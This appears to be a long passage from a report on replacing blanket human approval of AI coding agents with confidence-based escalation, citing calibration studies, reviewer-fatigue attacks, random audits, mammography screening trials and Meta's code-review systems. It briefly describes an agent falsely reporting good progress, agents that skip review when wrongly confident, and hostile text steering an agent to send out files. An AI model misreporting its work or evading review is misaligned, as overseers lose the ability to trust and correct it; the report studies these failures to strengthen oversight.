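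If a third of the cases seen by the reviewer with 48 alerts were tests, she would have 24 more cases to review, which would take two hours. If the tests lowered her miss rate by ten percentage points, she would stop about 0.8 more harmful actions. The tests would then be worth the time if missing a harmful action is at least as bad as spending the time needed for about 29 reviews. The extra false alarms would raise that figure.

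Epping and colleagues also had some participants give a probability instead of a yes or no. They corrected each person's probabilities, averaged nine people's and then corrected the average. Both corrections used the test images and a formula of the same form as Platt scaling. With 20% of cells cancerous in both sets, the corrected average missed about 9% of cancers, compared with 28% for nine yes-or-no votes. But correcting a single person's answers raised that person's misses to about 60%, so the method doesn't suit a team with one reviewer per case.

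Rotating reviewers helps if they get worse during a session, as Anthropic's testers did. In Turan's model, one reviewer who handles 80 dangerous actions in a row catches about 65% of them, while two who handle 40 each catch about 94%. But Pesenti's participants were as accurate at the end of 150 images as at the start, so rotating them would not have helped. Rotation also replaces a reviewer who knows the project with one who doesn't. Before deciding whether to rotate, a team can plant test cases early and late in a shift to see whether its reviewers get worse.

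An alert budget limits how many questions reach a person. The simplest version escalates less when the reviewer is busy, which protects her attention but lets riskier actions run without review. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes fixing the escalation rate in advance, so that a surge in requests either narrows what the agent may do or requires a second approver. Narrowing the agent's scope is the better choice in an overload, because a second approver from the same team doubles the number of reviews when the queue is longest.

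Limits also matter because an attacker can overload reviewers deliberately. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks meant to tire reviewers into approving. In Turan's simulation, an attacker hides one malicious action behind harmless ones. If the filter escalates 88% of the harmless actions, 50 of them give the attacker a 40% chance of getting the malicious one approved. If it escalates 26%, the attacker needs about 100 harmless actions before the reviewer starts to make mistakes. Escalating less only raises the number of harmless actions needed, so a filter that faces attackers also needs a hard limit on what the agent may do.

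None of these remedies guarantees an answer, so the agent also needs a safe way to stop. A missing answer should never count as approval, because an attacker could then get actions approved by filling the queue. Stopping isn't always safe either, as the taxis in the traffic lanes showed. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* notes more generally that a gate with no exception can become unsafe when delay does more harm than the action. It recommends an emergency bypass that records who is responsible, the reason, the scope, the evidence available and what must happen afterwards.

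Whether a coding agent can stop safely depends largely on when it asks for approval. If it asks before starting a database change, it can wait overnight with everything still working. If it asks after renaming a column but before updating the invoicing code that reads it, invoicing stays broken until someone answers.

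## How miscalibration defeats escalation, and how to detect it

When an agent is overconfident, it stops sending questions to reviewers, and a team can easily mistake the lack of questions for good work. Overload is easier to notice because the reviewer can see the queue.

### What a few points of bias cost

Suppose an agent's stated confidence equals its true chance of being right, *p*, plus a constant bias, *μ*. The agent escalates when *p* + *μ* is below the threshold, which means when *p* is below the threshold minus *μ*. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that the expected cost rises as *μ* moves away from zero in either direction.

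If an error is as bad as 20 reviews, an agent should ask for review whenever its chance of being right is below 95%. An agent whose confidence runs 4 points too high asks only when its true chance is below 91%, so actions with a true chance of 91% to 95% go ahead without review. At 91%, the expected harm of going ahead is 9% of 20 reviews, or 1.8 reviews, which is 0.8 more than asking. At 94%, it is 0.2 more.

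The largest loss on a single action is *μ* × c_w, so the same bias does more damage when errors are more severe. If an error is as bad as 1,000 reviews, 4 points of overconfidence can cause a loss equal to 40 reviews on one action.

If confidence runs 4 points too low, the agent asks the reviewer whenever its true chance is below 99%. This includes actions it should have taken alone, each of which wastes up to 0.8 of a review. The table assumes that 40 of 1,000 actions have a true chance between 91% and 95% and 500 have one between 95% and 99%, spread evenly within each range.

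| Bias | Agent asks below a true chance of | Wrong choices per 1,000 actions | Total loss, in reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points too high | 91% | 40 actions go through without review | 16 |
| None | 95% | 0 | 0 |
| 4 points too low | 99% | 500 needless questions | 200 |

Underconfidence loses more here because the agent will probably get most of its actions right. At five minutes each, the 500 extra questions would take about 42 hours, and the reviewer would probably pay less attention to the ones that matter. If confidence ran 5 points too low, the agent would ask about every action short of certainty, which would in effect restore the old approval gate. But reviewers would notice the extra questions on the first day, whereas the 40 actions that overconfidence let through would never be sent to them.

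### Confidence that lags behind difficulty

In practice, confidence bias is rarely constant, because confidence changes too little with task difficulty. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models on six question sets. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time.

In one set, the researchers could control the difficulty exactly. Each model guessed a person's age at death from their sex and minimum age, then stated its chance of being within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US life tables gave the true chance. The models stated a 34.2% chance of being within one year, but the true chance was 9.6%. They stated an 80.5% chance of being within 20 years, but the true chance was 92.0%. Subtracting the 9-point average gap from every estimate would make the easy cases worse.

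Models that reason at length were much better calibrated on this test, with an average calibration error of 0.037 compared with 0.150 for the others, although such models had no advantage on Barkan's coding tasks. About 91% of the confidence values the other models stated were multiples of 5%, so thresholds of 96% and 99% would give the same result for nearly all of their answers.

*Beyond Confidence* (2026) compared twelve models on standard and hard tasks, and the gap between confidence and accuracy was larger on the hard tasks for every model. The GPT model's gap grew from 11 points to 37. The Claude model was about 2 points too cautious on standard tasks and 20 points too confident on hard ones. A team that checked the model only on standard tasks would have seen no reason to correct its overconfidence.

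On long tasks, an agent may also mistake activity for progress. In *ResearchGym* (2026), a test of agents on AI research tasks, one agent wrote "Pipeline is in strong state" when its average score was about 17, against a baseline of 3,395. It had just changed code or launched a job but had not tested the result.

### New versions and changed conditions

A threshold is valid only for the model version on which the team measured it. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examined five updates within model families and found that average accuracy can rise while the new version fails on individual cases that the old one got right. On multiple-choice questions and simpler maths, the new model's confidence best predicted these cases. On harder maths and code, comparing the two versions' probabilities worked better, but that requires access to the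 old version after the update. Newer models are also not always better calibrated, as *ConfidenceBench* (2026) and earlier tests found.

Automated reviewers have the same problem. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) ran the same 48 cases through the old and new versions of a judging model, with an acceptance threshold of 6.0 for both. The two versions agreed on about 88% of decisions. Adjusting the old scores to the new scale raised agreement to 91%, which eliminated only a quarter of the disagreements. These figures are rough because each check used only 24 cases.

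The tasks can also change while the model stays the same. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) tested a guard that judges agents' replies by text similarity. The researchers raised its threshold until it gave no alerts on 192 legitimate replies from each of two models. On new legitimate tasks, it flagged 7.8% of one model's replies and 35.9% of the other's. For the first model, raising the threshold also cut the bad replies it caught from 11 of 19 to 1. A reviewer can therefore receive many more alerts from a guard that now catches less harm.

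A threshold with a statistical guarantee fails in the same way when the conditions behind the guarantee change. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) report that, in tests of small models on multiple-choice questions, they had to recalibrate after a change of prompt to restore their method's guarantees (*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*).

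Learned deferral rules may be especially fragile. In *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, Wundram and Baumgartner (2025) compared two such rules with five based on the model's uncertainty, for detecting glaucoma in photographs of the eye. When they added noise to the images, one learned rule deferred images that the model would have got right and kept ones it got wrong. Most of the uncertainty-based rules held up better, but a slight change in threshold made some of them defer every image.

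Pearson, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration*, argue that a system in changing conditions should switch between deferral policies according to its uncertainty. A thesis summary with the same title, by Pearson (2024), describes one way to do this. The system measures how closely each case resembles its training data, sends unfamiliar cases straight to a person, and applies a learned deferral rule to the rest.

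Pearson tested this on synthetic bank-fraud data with simulated experts, after altering a fifth of the test cases. Under the heaviest alteration, errors cost 4.83 units per 100 cases with the switching system, 5.89 with the learned rule alone, and 5.75 with a simpler policy that sent only unfamiliar cases to people. The simpler policy beat the learned rule in about 78% of tests with medium or heavy alteration. With lighter alteration, and people taking 40% to 50% of cases, the learned rule did better about 94% of the time. The results support switching, though real changes in fraud may be harder to recognise than artificial noise.

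### Averages that hide a failing group

Raising a threshold can improve the average while making unreviewed work worse for one group of cases. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested models on five datasets and let them decline the cases they were least sure about. Average accuracy rose on all five, but on a set of celebrity photographs it fell for the worst-served group, because the model's most confident answers about that group were often wrong. On a set of sentence pairs, when the model answered only half the cases, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% for the worst group but from 77% to 95% for the next-worst.

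In one of their examples, a model that reads X-rays may learn to look for a chest tube, because doctors commonly treat fluid around the lung with one. It can then confidently clear a patient who has fluid but no tube, and who may still be waiting for treatment.

A coding agent could learn a similar shortcut, such as treating any inactive branch as abandoned. In this hypothetical example, the agent acts without approval only when its confidence is above the threshold.

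| | Edits | Branch deletions | All actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actions | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Right, over all actions | 90% | 60% | 87% |
| Actions above the threshold | 700 | 50 | 750 |
| Right, among those above the threshold | 99% | 50% | 96% |

Half of the deletions that run without review are wrong, a higher share than before the team set a threshold. A team that looks only at the overall figures would miss this, because overall accuracy rises from 87% to 96%.

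Separate thresholds help if the team can identify the groups. When Salem and colleagues changed the mix of easy and hard questions, a single threshold exceeded its error limit in up to 47% of trials. Without such a change, separate thresholds by difficulty kept two of the three models within the limit in all 500 trials, while a single threshold exceeded it in 9% to 11%. But one of those two models answered only 48% of the questions, down from 85%. For an agent, that would mean sending reviewers more than three times as many questions.

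### Shared mistakes and rewards for finishing

A second judge adds less than its accuracy suggests if it fails on the same cases as the first. The commands that got past Anthropic's classifier also tended to get past its testers. Asking the second judge to look for faults can reduce this overlap. When Kaddour and colleagues had three models judge coding tasks before starting them, the models mostly agreed and were mostly wrong. When told to look for bugs in the finished patches, all three agreed on only 44% of the tasks, and 38% of those shared judgments were right, so agreement was still a poor reason to skip a review.

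The estimate of a reviewer's reliability can also go wrong, because people's reliability changes over time. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) allows for this by giving the deferral rule a record of how the expert's recent decisions turned out. In tests on image classification, medical diagnosis and hate speech, this method adapted to changes better than earlier methods. A team could use it only where they quickly learn whether each decision was right, for example by planting cases with known answers.

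Training may also push an agent towards overconfidence. Michael and colleagues note that training on human feedback could do this if people prefer assured answers. The incentive is stronger if training gives one point for a finished task and nothing for a question. An agent with a 30% chance of success then scores 0.3 points on average by going ahead and none by asking, and going ahead scores higher at any chance of success above zero. If a failure loses one point, the agent should ask only when its chance of success is below 50%. To raise that threshold to 95%, a failure would have to lose 19 points.

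The evidence that such rewards have shaped current agents is indirect. Kaddour and colleagues found that, across all their methods, 62% of predictions on failed tasks were for a 70% or higher chance of success, while only 11% of predictions on solved tasks were for a chance below 30%. A reward for finishing could produce that imbalance, but so could difficult tasks alone.

### Who decides when the agent is checked

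If an agent's confidence determines when a person reviews its work, the agent decides when it is checked, like a company that chooses which invoices its accountant examines. The error that makes an action wrong often also makes the agent confident in it. An agent that mistakes an inactive branch for an abandoned one has no reason to ask before deleting it. Hostile text that persuades an agent to send out a file can also persuade it that the user wanted the file sent.

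The objection is strongest for permissions, because an agent that wrongly thinks it has permission won't ask for it. A team therefore shouldn't let the agent alone decide when it needs permission.

The usual reply is that fixed rules for irreversible steps, spending limits, an automated reviewer and Pearson's test of familiarity can all send an action to a person whatever confidence the agent states. This answers much of the objection and is a good reason to use several triggers, but the benefit depends on how much their misses overlap. For example, if the agent's stated confidence flags 70% of harmful actions and an outside check flags 50%, together they flag 85% if their misses are independent, but only 70% if the outside check flags only harmful actions that the agent's confidence had already flagged.

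Outside triggers also have blind spots. A fixed rule covers only the cases its author anticipated, and a familiarity check will pass a wrong deletion that looks like many correct ones. A second model may have learned the same shortcuts as the agent. Random selection is the only trigger that doesn't depend on anyone's judgment of which actions look dangerous. It catches little harm, but reviewing the selected actions shows how much the other triggers miss.

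### Checking what nobody escalated

Escalation records can't show which harmful actions a rule missed. Suppose an agent takes 200 harmful actions in one month and the rule flags 160 of them, but the next month it flags only 80 harmful actions. The agent may have become safer, taking 100 harmful actions while the rule still flagged 80% of them. Or it may have taken 200 again while the rule flagged only 40%. The records look the same in both cases, and a team hoping for improvement will believe the agent became safer. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, where outcomes are known only for some cases. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022), a review of the limits of learning to defer, lists it among its subjects.

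The team audits a random sample of the actions that ran without review, checking whether each was harmful. If the true share of harmful actions is *q*, the chance that *n* independent checks find none is (1 − *q*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 5% gives an upper limit on *q* of about 3/*n*, known as the rule of three. Salem and colleagues apply it to their own results, where no violations in 500 trials is still consistent with a true rate of up to 0.6%.

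| Harmful actions found in the sample | Limit on the true rate | Checks needed to show it is below 1% | Checks needed to show it is below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 475 | 4,750 |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | 630 | 6,300 |

A team that audits 190 actions a week needs about 16 weeks to reach 3,000 clean checks, and it may have changed models by then. Actions from the same session tend to succeed or fail together, so 100 checks from one session provide much less evidence than one check from each of 100 sessions.

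The checker's mistakes weaken the result further. If she recognises only 60% of harmful actions, finding none in a sample of *n* actions puts the upper bound on the true rate at about 5/*n*, and the team needs 5,000 checks instead of 3,000 to establish the same bound. She should look at what the action did, including anything that went wrong afterwards, before reading the agent's explanation.

The reviewer can make better use of her time by checking a larger share of some kinds of action. Suppose 9,000 of the unreviewed actions in a week are edits and 500 are database changes. She could check 90 edits and 100 database changes. Each harmful edit in the sample then represents 100 harmful edits that week, and each harmful database change represents 5. If the team counted each as one, its total would be badly wrong.

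The same sample can also reveal bias in the agent's stated confidence. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), calibration measures need only a confidence score and a judgment of correctness for each case. Escalated cases can't provide these for high-confidence actions, because they all fall below the threshold. If the agent's stated confidence averages 97% on 190 randomly sampled actions but its true accuracy is 93%, the checker will find 11 or more errors about 80% of the time, compared with about 3% if the agent is calibrated. A few hundred checks can expose a bias of a few percentage points, while limiting rare harm takes thousands.

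### Running the rule beside the old gate

A team can run the new rule in shadow before it removes a gate. People still review every action, and the software records which ones the rule would have escalated, without showing this to the reviewers. If the reviewers and a later check find 40 harmful actions and the rule would have escalated 34 of them, it caught 85%. With so few cases, the true share could plausibly be from 70% to 94%, so a team that needs at least 80% should keep the gate for longer.

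This estimate is probably too high, since people and models tend to miss the same actions and the count includes only harm that someone noticed. Planted cases help because the team knows about all of them. Shadow running can't show how carefully reviewers will work once they receive only the escalated cases. A team can test this effect by applying the new rule to a few projects first.

A fixed set of cases makes later changes easier to check. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* used 288 calls to compare a judging model with its replacement, running each of 48 cases three times on each model. Its procedure distinguishes a decline in the judge's quality from a shift in its scores. In one comparison, the procedure indicated that the new judge needed recalibration but did not flag it as worse, and a later inspection supported that result. Teams should replace some of the fixed cases with recent ones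 from time to time, since *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* shows that good results on old cases may be a poor guide to performance on new work.

After the change, the team can leave the old gate on in one in twenty sessions, chosen at random. Reviewers in those sessions can stop harm before it happens, which a later audit can't do, and the team keeps an up-to-date comparison with the old gate.

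### Warning signs and restoring the gate

A model can raise fewer false alarms while missing more harm. In Pearson's data, a fraud detection model caught 58% of the fraud in the month used to set its threshold, but 51% in later use. Its false alarm rate also fell, from 5% to 4.2%, which reviewers might have welcomed.

| Warning sign | Harmless explanation | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The agent asks less often at the same threshold | The work got easier | Compare stated confidence with results in the audit sample |
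| The agent asks much more often | Many agents met the same fault | Group the questions by cause |
| More cases look unlike past ones | A new project started | Audit that project separately |
| Reviewers approve nearly every escalated action | The agent is too cautious | Plant harmful cases among the escalated ones |
| People undo more of the agent's unreviewed work | The team changed its plans | Read the reasons for a sample of the reversals |

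Before removing an approval gate, the team should write down the conditions for restoring it, because afterwards anyone who enjoys the faster work has a motive to explain away a bad result. If an unreviewed action causes severe harm, the team should restore the gate for that kind of action the same day and keep it until the team knows why the escalation rule missed the action. The team should also restore the gate after a new model version or a rewritten prompt, until it has rerun the fixed cases and completed another shadow run. If nobody has done the audits, the team should restore the gate because it no longer has evidence that the rule works.

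For ordinary errors, the team can decide in advance how many harmful actions will trigger a response. Suppose it wants no more than 0.1% of unreviewed actions to be harmful and checks 190 a week. If the true rate is exactly 0.1%, one harmful action will turn up in about one week in six, so finding one is a reason to enlarge the next sample. Two or more will turn up in fewer than one week in fifty, so finding two or more is enough to restore the gate. Removing the gate again should require stronger evidence than restoring it did, because a few clean weeks at 190 checks can't show that the rate is below 0.1%.

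A full gate may no longer be practical by then. Reviewing 10,000 actions a week at one minute each would take more than four people working full time. If those people have moved to other work, the team should restore the gate only for the kinds of action that failed, and keep the agent from taking those actions when nobody is free to review them.

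## Results where selective review replaced a fixed check

Breast screening and software releases traditionally apply the same check to every case. People in both fields have replaced part of that check with checks on selected cases, and have published results at a larger scale than any team with AI agents has.

### Breast scans with one reader or two

In European screening programmes, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether software could decide which scans need the second reader, randomly assigning 105,934 women to standard double reading or to the software-guided process (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*).

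In the new arrangement, an AI system gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each scan that scored 1 to 9, and two read each scan that scored 10 (7.2% of the total). The old rule applied to the fewer than 1% of scans that the software failed to score.

| | Two readers for every scan | Readers assigned by AI score |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 52,872 | 53,043 |
| Readings by radiologists | 109,692 | 61,248 |
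| Cancers found at screening | 262 | 338 |
| False positives | 765 | 772 |
| Cancers appearing between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Share of all cancers, including those appearing between screenings, that screening found | 73.8% | 80.5% |

The radiologists did 44% fewer readings. The last two rows come from the trial's final results, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). Cancers that appear between screenings, or within two years of the last one, are the ones that screening missed, so counting them works like an audit of every case that nobody flagged.

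The researchers had decided in advance to accept the new arrangement if it led to at most 20% more of these missed cancers. It led to 12% fewer, though the true difference could plausibly be from 35% fewer to 18% more.

The gain in detection is harder to interpret. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but only about 11 fewer appeared afterwards, and chance could explain that smaller difference. Because random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of cancers, many of the extra ones would probably have come to light only after the follow-up ended, or never. Hernström and colleagues report that most of the extra cancers were small invasive tumours and that the least aggressive early growths did not increase, which suggests useful early detection.

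The trial also can't separate the effect of choosing cases from the effect of helping the reader. Radiologists saw the score while they read, and after their own reading they could display marks on suspicious areas of scans that scored 8 or more. The researchers wanted the score to make radiologists more alert where cancer was more likely. Radiologists still often overruled the software. They were told to call back every woman whose scan was in roughly the top 1% for risk, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, and they called back 39% of them.

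A person read every scan in both groups, so MASAI supports making a second check selective. It doesn't test removing the only one.

### What Germany's larger study can't show

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a German study of 461,818 women at 12 screening sites. Two radiologists still read every scan, but each could choose for each scan whether to use the AI software. The software tagged 57% of scans as normal. If a radiologist saw nothing suspicious in a scan that the software rated as highly suspicious, it showed an alert and prompted a second look.

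After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when one or both used the software, compared with 5.7 when neither did. The software's alerts appeared on 2,233 scans and led to 204 cancer diagnoses, about one for every 11 alerts.

Because the radiologists chose when to use the software, the two groups of scans differed. The software tagged 59% of scans as normal in the AI group and 53% in the other. Radiologists called back more women in the AI group before adjustment (44.5 per 1,000, compared with 38.4), but slightly fewer after it. The adjustment accounted for who read each scan and how the software rated it, but couldn't remove the influence of other reasons for using the software on one scan and not another. A test that should have shown no effect showed almost none, but its margin of error was about 10 percentage points either way, which leaves room for some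 bias. The study counted cancers found and women called back, so it can't show how many cancers everyone missed.

Radiologists read every scan in PRAIM. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if radiologists had skipped the scans the software tagged normal, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without the software, and 15% fewer women would have been called back.

That calculation may be slightly optimistic. Radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers among 154,891 scans tagged normal, or one in about 7,700. In the other group, where nobody saw the tags, they found 25 among 107,164, or one in about 4,300. The difference is borderline statistically significant, but radiologists who saw the tag may have looked less closely. Even at the higher rate, skipping the scans tagged normal in the AI group would have missed about 36 cancers, far fewer than the 204 found after an alert.

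### Holding back only the riskiest code changes

Software companies often stop releasing changes during busy periods such as Black Friday. These code freezes delay harmless changes along with dangerous ones. Meta at one point had experts list the parts of its code to freeze, but this delayed even edits to comments in those parts. It then adopted a model that scores each change by its risk of causing a serious incident.

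Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024), in *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, tested several such models on 181,052 past changes, 305 of which caused serious incidents. The table shows the share of incidents that came from the changes each model would have held.

| Share of changes held | Simple statistical model | Best language model | Changes held per incident caught, best model |
|---|---|---|---|
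| 5% (weekends) | 18.7% | 26.2% | 113 |
| 10% | 27.9% | 42.3% | 140 |
| 50% (busiest periods) | 84.6% | 88.5% | 335 |

For agents, the first column is the escalation rate and the next two are flagged shares. Raising the escalation rate from 10% to 50% would hold about 72,000 more changes and catch 141 more incidents, or about 510 more changes delayed for each extra incident caught. That may be worthwhile on Black Friday but not on an ordinary day. The half of the changes that would still go ahead caused 35 incidents.

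The best model was a language model that Meta trained on its own code changes and then on past incidents. Without the incident training, it did worse than the simple statistical model, which used about a dozen facts such as the number of files changed and the author's experience. On changes from another part of the company, the best model caught 39.4% of incidents at the 10% setting, nearly as high a share as before.

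These figures measure which changes a model would have held, not what a reviewer would have found in them. An author whose change Meta holds can revise it, ask a manager for an exception or wait until the freeze ends, and a dangerous change that is only delayed may still cause the same incident.

Meta's *The state of the research* (2025) reports that the scores let developers release more than 10,000 changes during a major event in 2024 with "minimal production impact", but gives no count of incidents. If those changes were as risky as the safer half in the back-test, they would have caused about four serious incidents. Amazon's Prime Video is studying the same approach for live events. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) proposes scoring changes by their content alone, so that the score also works for projects with no history. The score would flag risky changes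 for engineers to review and decide on.

Meta also tested extra review in a randomized trial on more than 15,000 changes from the riskiest 5%, reported in *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* (Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, 2026). Assigning an additional reviewer, and warning authors who tried to go ahead without approval, raised the share of changes that ended below the high-risk threshold by 9.56%. Reviewing time rose by only 0.45%.

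The trial measured only the risk score, and a change can get a lower score without becoming safer. Incident counts would have been a better measure, but incidents are rare even among risky changes. At one incident per 113 changes, each half of the trial would have had about 66 incidents, too few to reliably detect a drop smaller than about 40%.

### Releasing changes that nobody reviews

Meta's RADAR system releases some code changes with no human review. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) report in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* that developers were submitting 51% more changes than a year earlier, mostly because of AI agents, and that a shrinking share of changes got a review within a day.

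RADAR first applies fixed rules that exclude, for example, open-source code and code covered by financial reporting law. It then checks the risk score, and a language model reads the change. The model must be at least 8 out of 10 confident that the change is safe and find no sign of risk. Changes that fail any of these checks go to a person. Approved changes from automated tools take effect after a delay, during which a person can still reject them. (Some fully scripted edits skip the individual checks because Meta approves the script instead.)

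By May 2026, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and released 331,720 of them. The changes it reviewed caused incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes, and developers reversed them one-third as often.

These comparisons have the same weakness as Anthropic's comparison of manual and auto mode, because the two groups did different work. RADAR picks changes that are likely to be safe. In the back-test of 2023 changes, when no reviews were skipped, the safer half caused incidents at about an eighth of the rate of the riskier half. RADAR also favours changes such as removing unused code, which would widen the gap. The published rate covers all the changes that RADAR reviewed, including the 38% it didn't release. If none of those 38% caused an incident, the rate among released changes would be about a thirty-first of the rate for other changes. That is still low, but it doesn't show what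 the skipped reviews would have caught. To find out, Meta would have to send reviewers a random sample of the changes RADAR approved.

Meta also relaxed its risk threshold from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%, and Adams and colleagues conclude that safety didn't suffer. However, they give only one pair of rates for the whole period, so readers can't compare the results before and after the threshold changed. They report that the median time in review was 35% lower than for changes that people reviewed. Their other headline figure, a reduction of "over 330%" in the time to finish a change, can't be literally true.

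One of RADAR's rules would be easy to copy for agents. Meta's coding agent works from standard sets of instructions, such as one for removing unused code, and each set can skip review only after 60 days without an incident. A short clean record can mislead, though. The back-test averaged about one incident per 590 changes, and at that rate a set would have a 36% chance of getting through 600 changes without one. A team would need about 1,800 clean changes to be 95% confident that a set was safer than average.

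### When people and AI decide together

In a 2024 meta-analysis, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and combinations of the two. On average, the combinations did better than people alone but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. Compared with that better performer, combinations tended to do worse on decision tasks and when the AI alone outperformed the person, and better when the person alone outperformed the AI.

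The experiments are from 2023 or earlier, and in most of them a person decided every case after seeing the AI's answer. Selective escalation instead divides the cases between the AI and a person, so the average result of these experiments doesn't predict how well it will work. The pattern does fit Anthropic's test of dangerous commands, in which people with the final say over the classifier's blocks would have approved most of the commands.

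Later results are mixed. *Augmentation or erosion?* finds the strongest evidence that AI helps clinicians in breast screening and colonoscopy, where researchers have run randomized trials. In the 2025 study of clinicians treating breathing failure, replacing wrong predictions with a deferral message recovered only part of the clinicians' lost accuracy. MASAI compared radiologists with and without AI support, and had no group in which the AI worked alone. It therefore shows that the combination of radiologist and AI beat the old check, which is what a team replacing a gate needs to know, but not whether the radiologists improved on the AI.

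### How far the same conditions hold for agents

A cancer registry recorded later diagnoses for every woman in MASAI, flagged or not, so the trial's missed cancers could be counted. CoDoC also relied on confirmed diagnoses. At Meta, experts trace each serious incident to the change that caused it. An agent's log makes tracing even easier because it records every action, but someone has to notice the harm first. Failed releases and reversed changes are noticed within days, but a leaked file may never be discovered, so a team can't validate a rule for leaks by waiting for complaints.

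Conditions in screening also change slowly, whereas agents get new models and new kinds of work every few months. Even there, a new version of the software can change who gets a second reader. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* compared a newer version of MASAI's software with the one in the trial. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the older one. Both gave it to about 45% of the cancers that appeared between screenings. The update looks like an improvement, but the trial's results are for the older version. Meta's 2023 back-test is also dated, because the average size of the changes its developers release roughly doubled in the year before the RADAR paper.

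The biggest difference between MASAI and agent approval may be the reviewers. Of MASAI's 16 radiologists, 11 read more than 5,000 scans a year, and because every scan still had at least one reader, the radiologists kept seeing normal cases. Few people who approve an agent's commands have comparable training or practice. The closest match to MASAI is a company that requires two people to approve each database change and wants to drop the second approval for low-risk changes.

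Screening programmes also knew how well the old check worked. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites detection rates of about 70% to 72% for the German programme, even with two readers. That knowledge let MASAI's researchers say in advance how much worse a result they would accept. Few teams know their gate's catch rate, although they can estimate it with planted cases.

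A team that knows how often harmful actions get past its gate can run the same kind of trial by randomly assigning sessions to the old gate or the new rule. Suppose the old gate misses one harmful action in every 1,000 actions, the new rule is equally good, and every miss eventually comes to light. For an 80% chance of showing that the new rule lets through at most 20% more harm, the team needs about 470 misses, or 470,000 actions, in each group. Showing that it lets through less than twice as much takes about 33 misses, or 33,000 actions, in each group. MASAI met its 20% limit with only about 80 to 90 misses in each group because the new arrangement did better than the old one. An agent that takes 10,000 actions a week could rule out a doubling in about seven weeks, but the 20% test would take nearly two years, and the team would probably have replaced the model by then.

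Code changes also have safeguards that many agent actions lack. Tests run before a change takes effect, the release happens in stages, and engineers can reverse it. Meta's results therefore apply best to code that an agent proposes, and much less to an email or a payment, which takes effect as soon as the agent acts.
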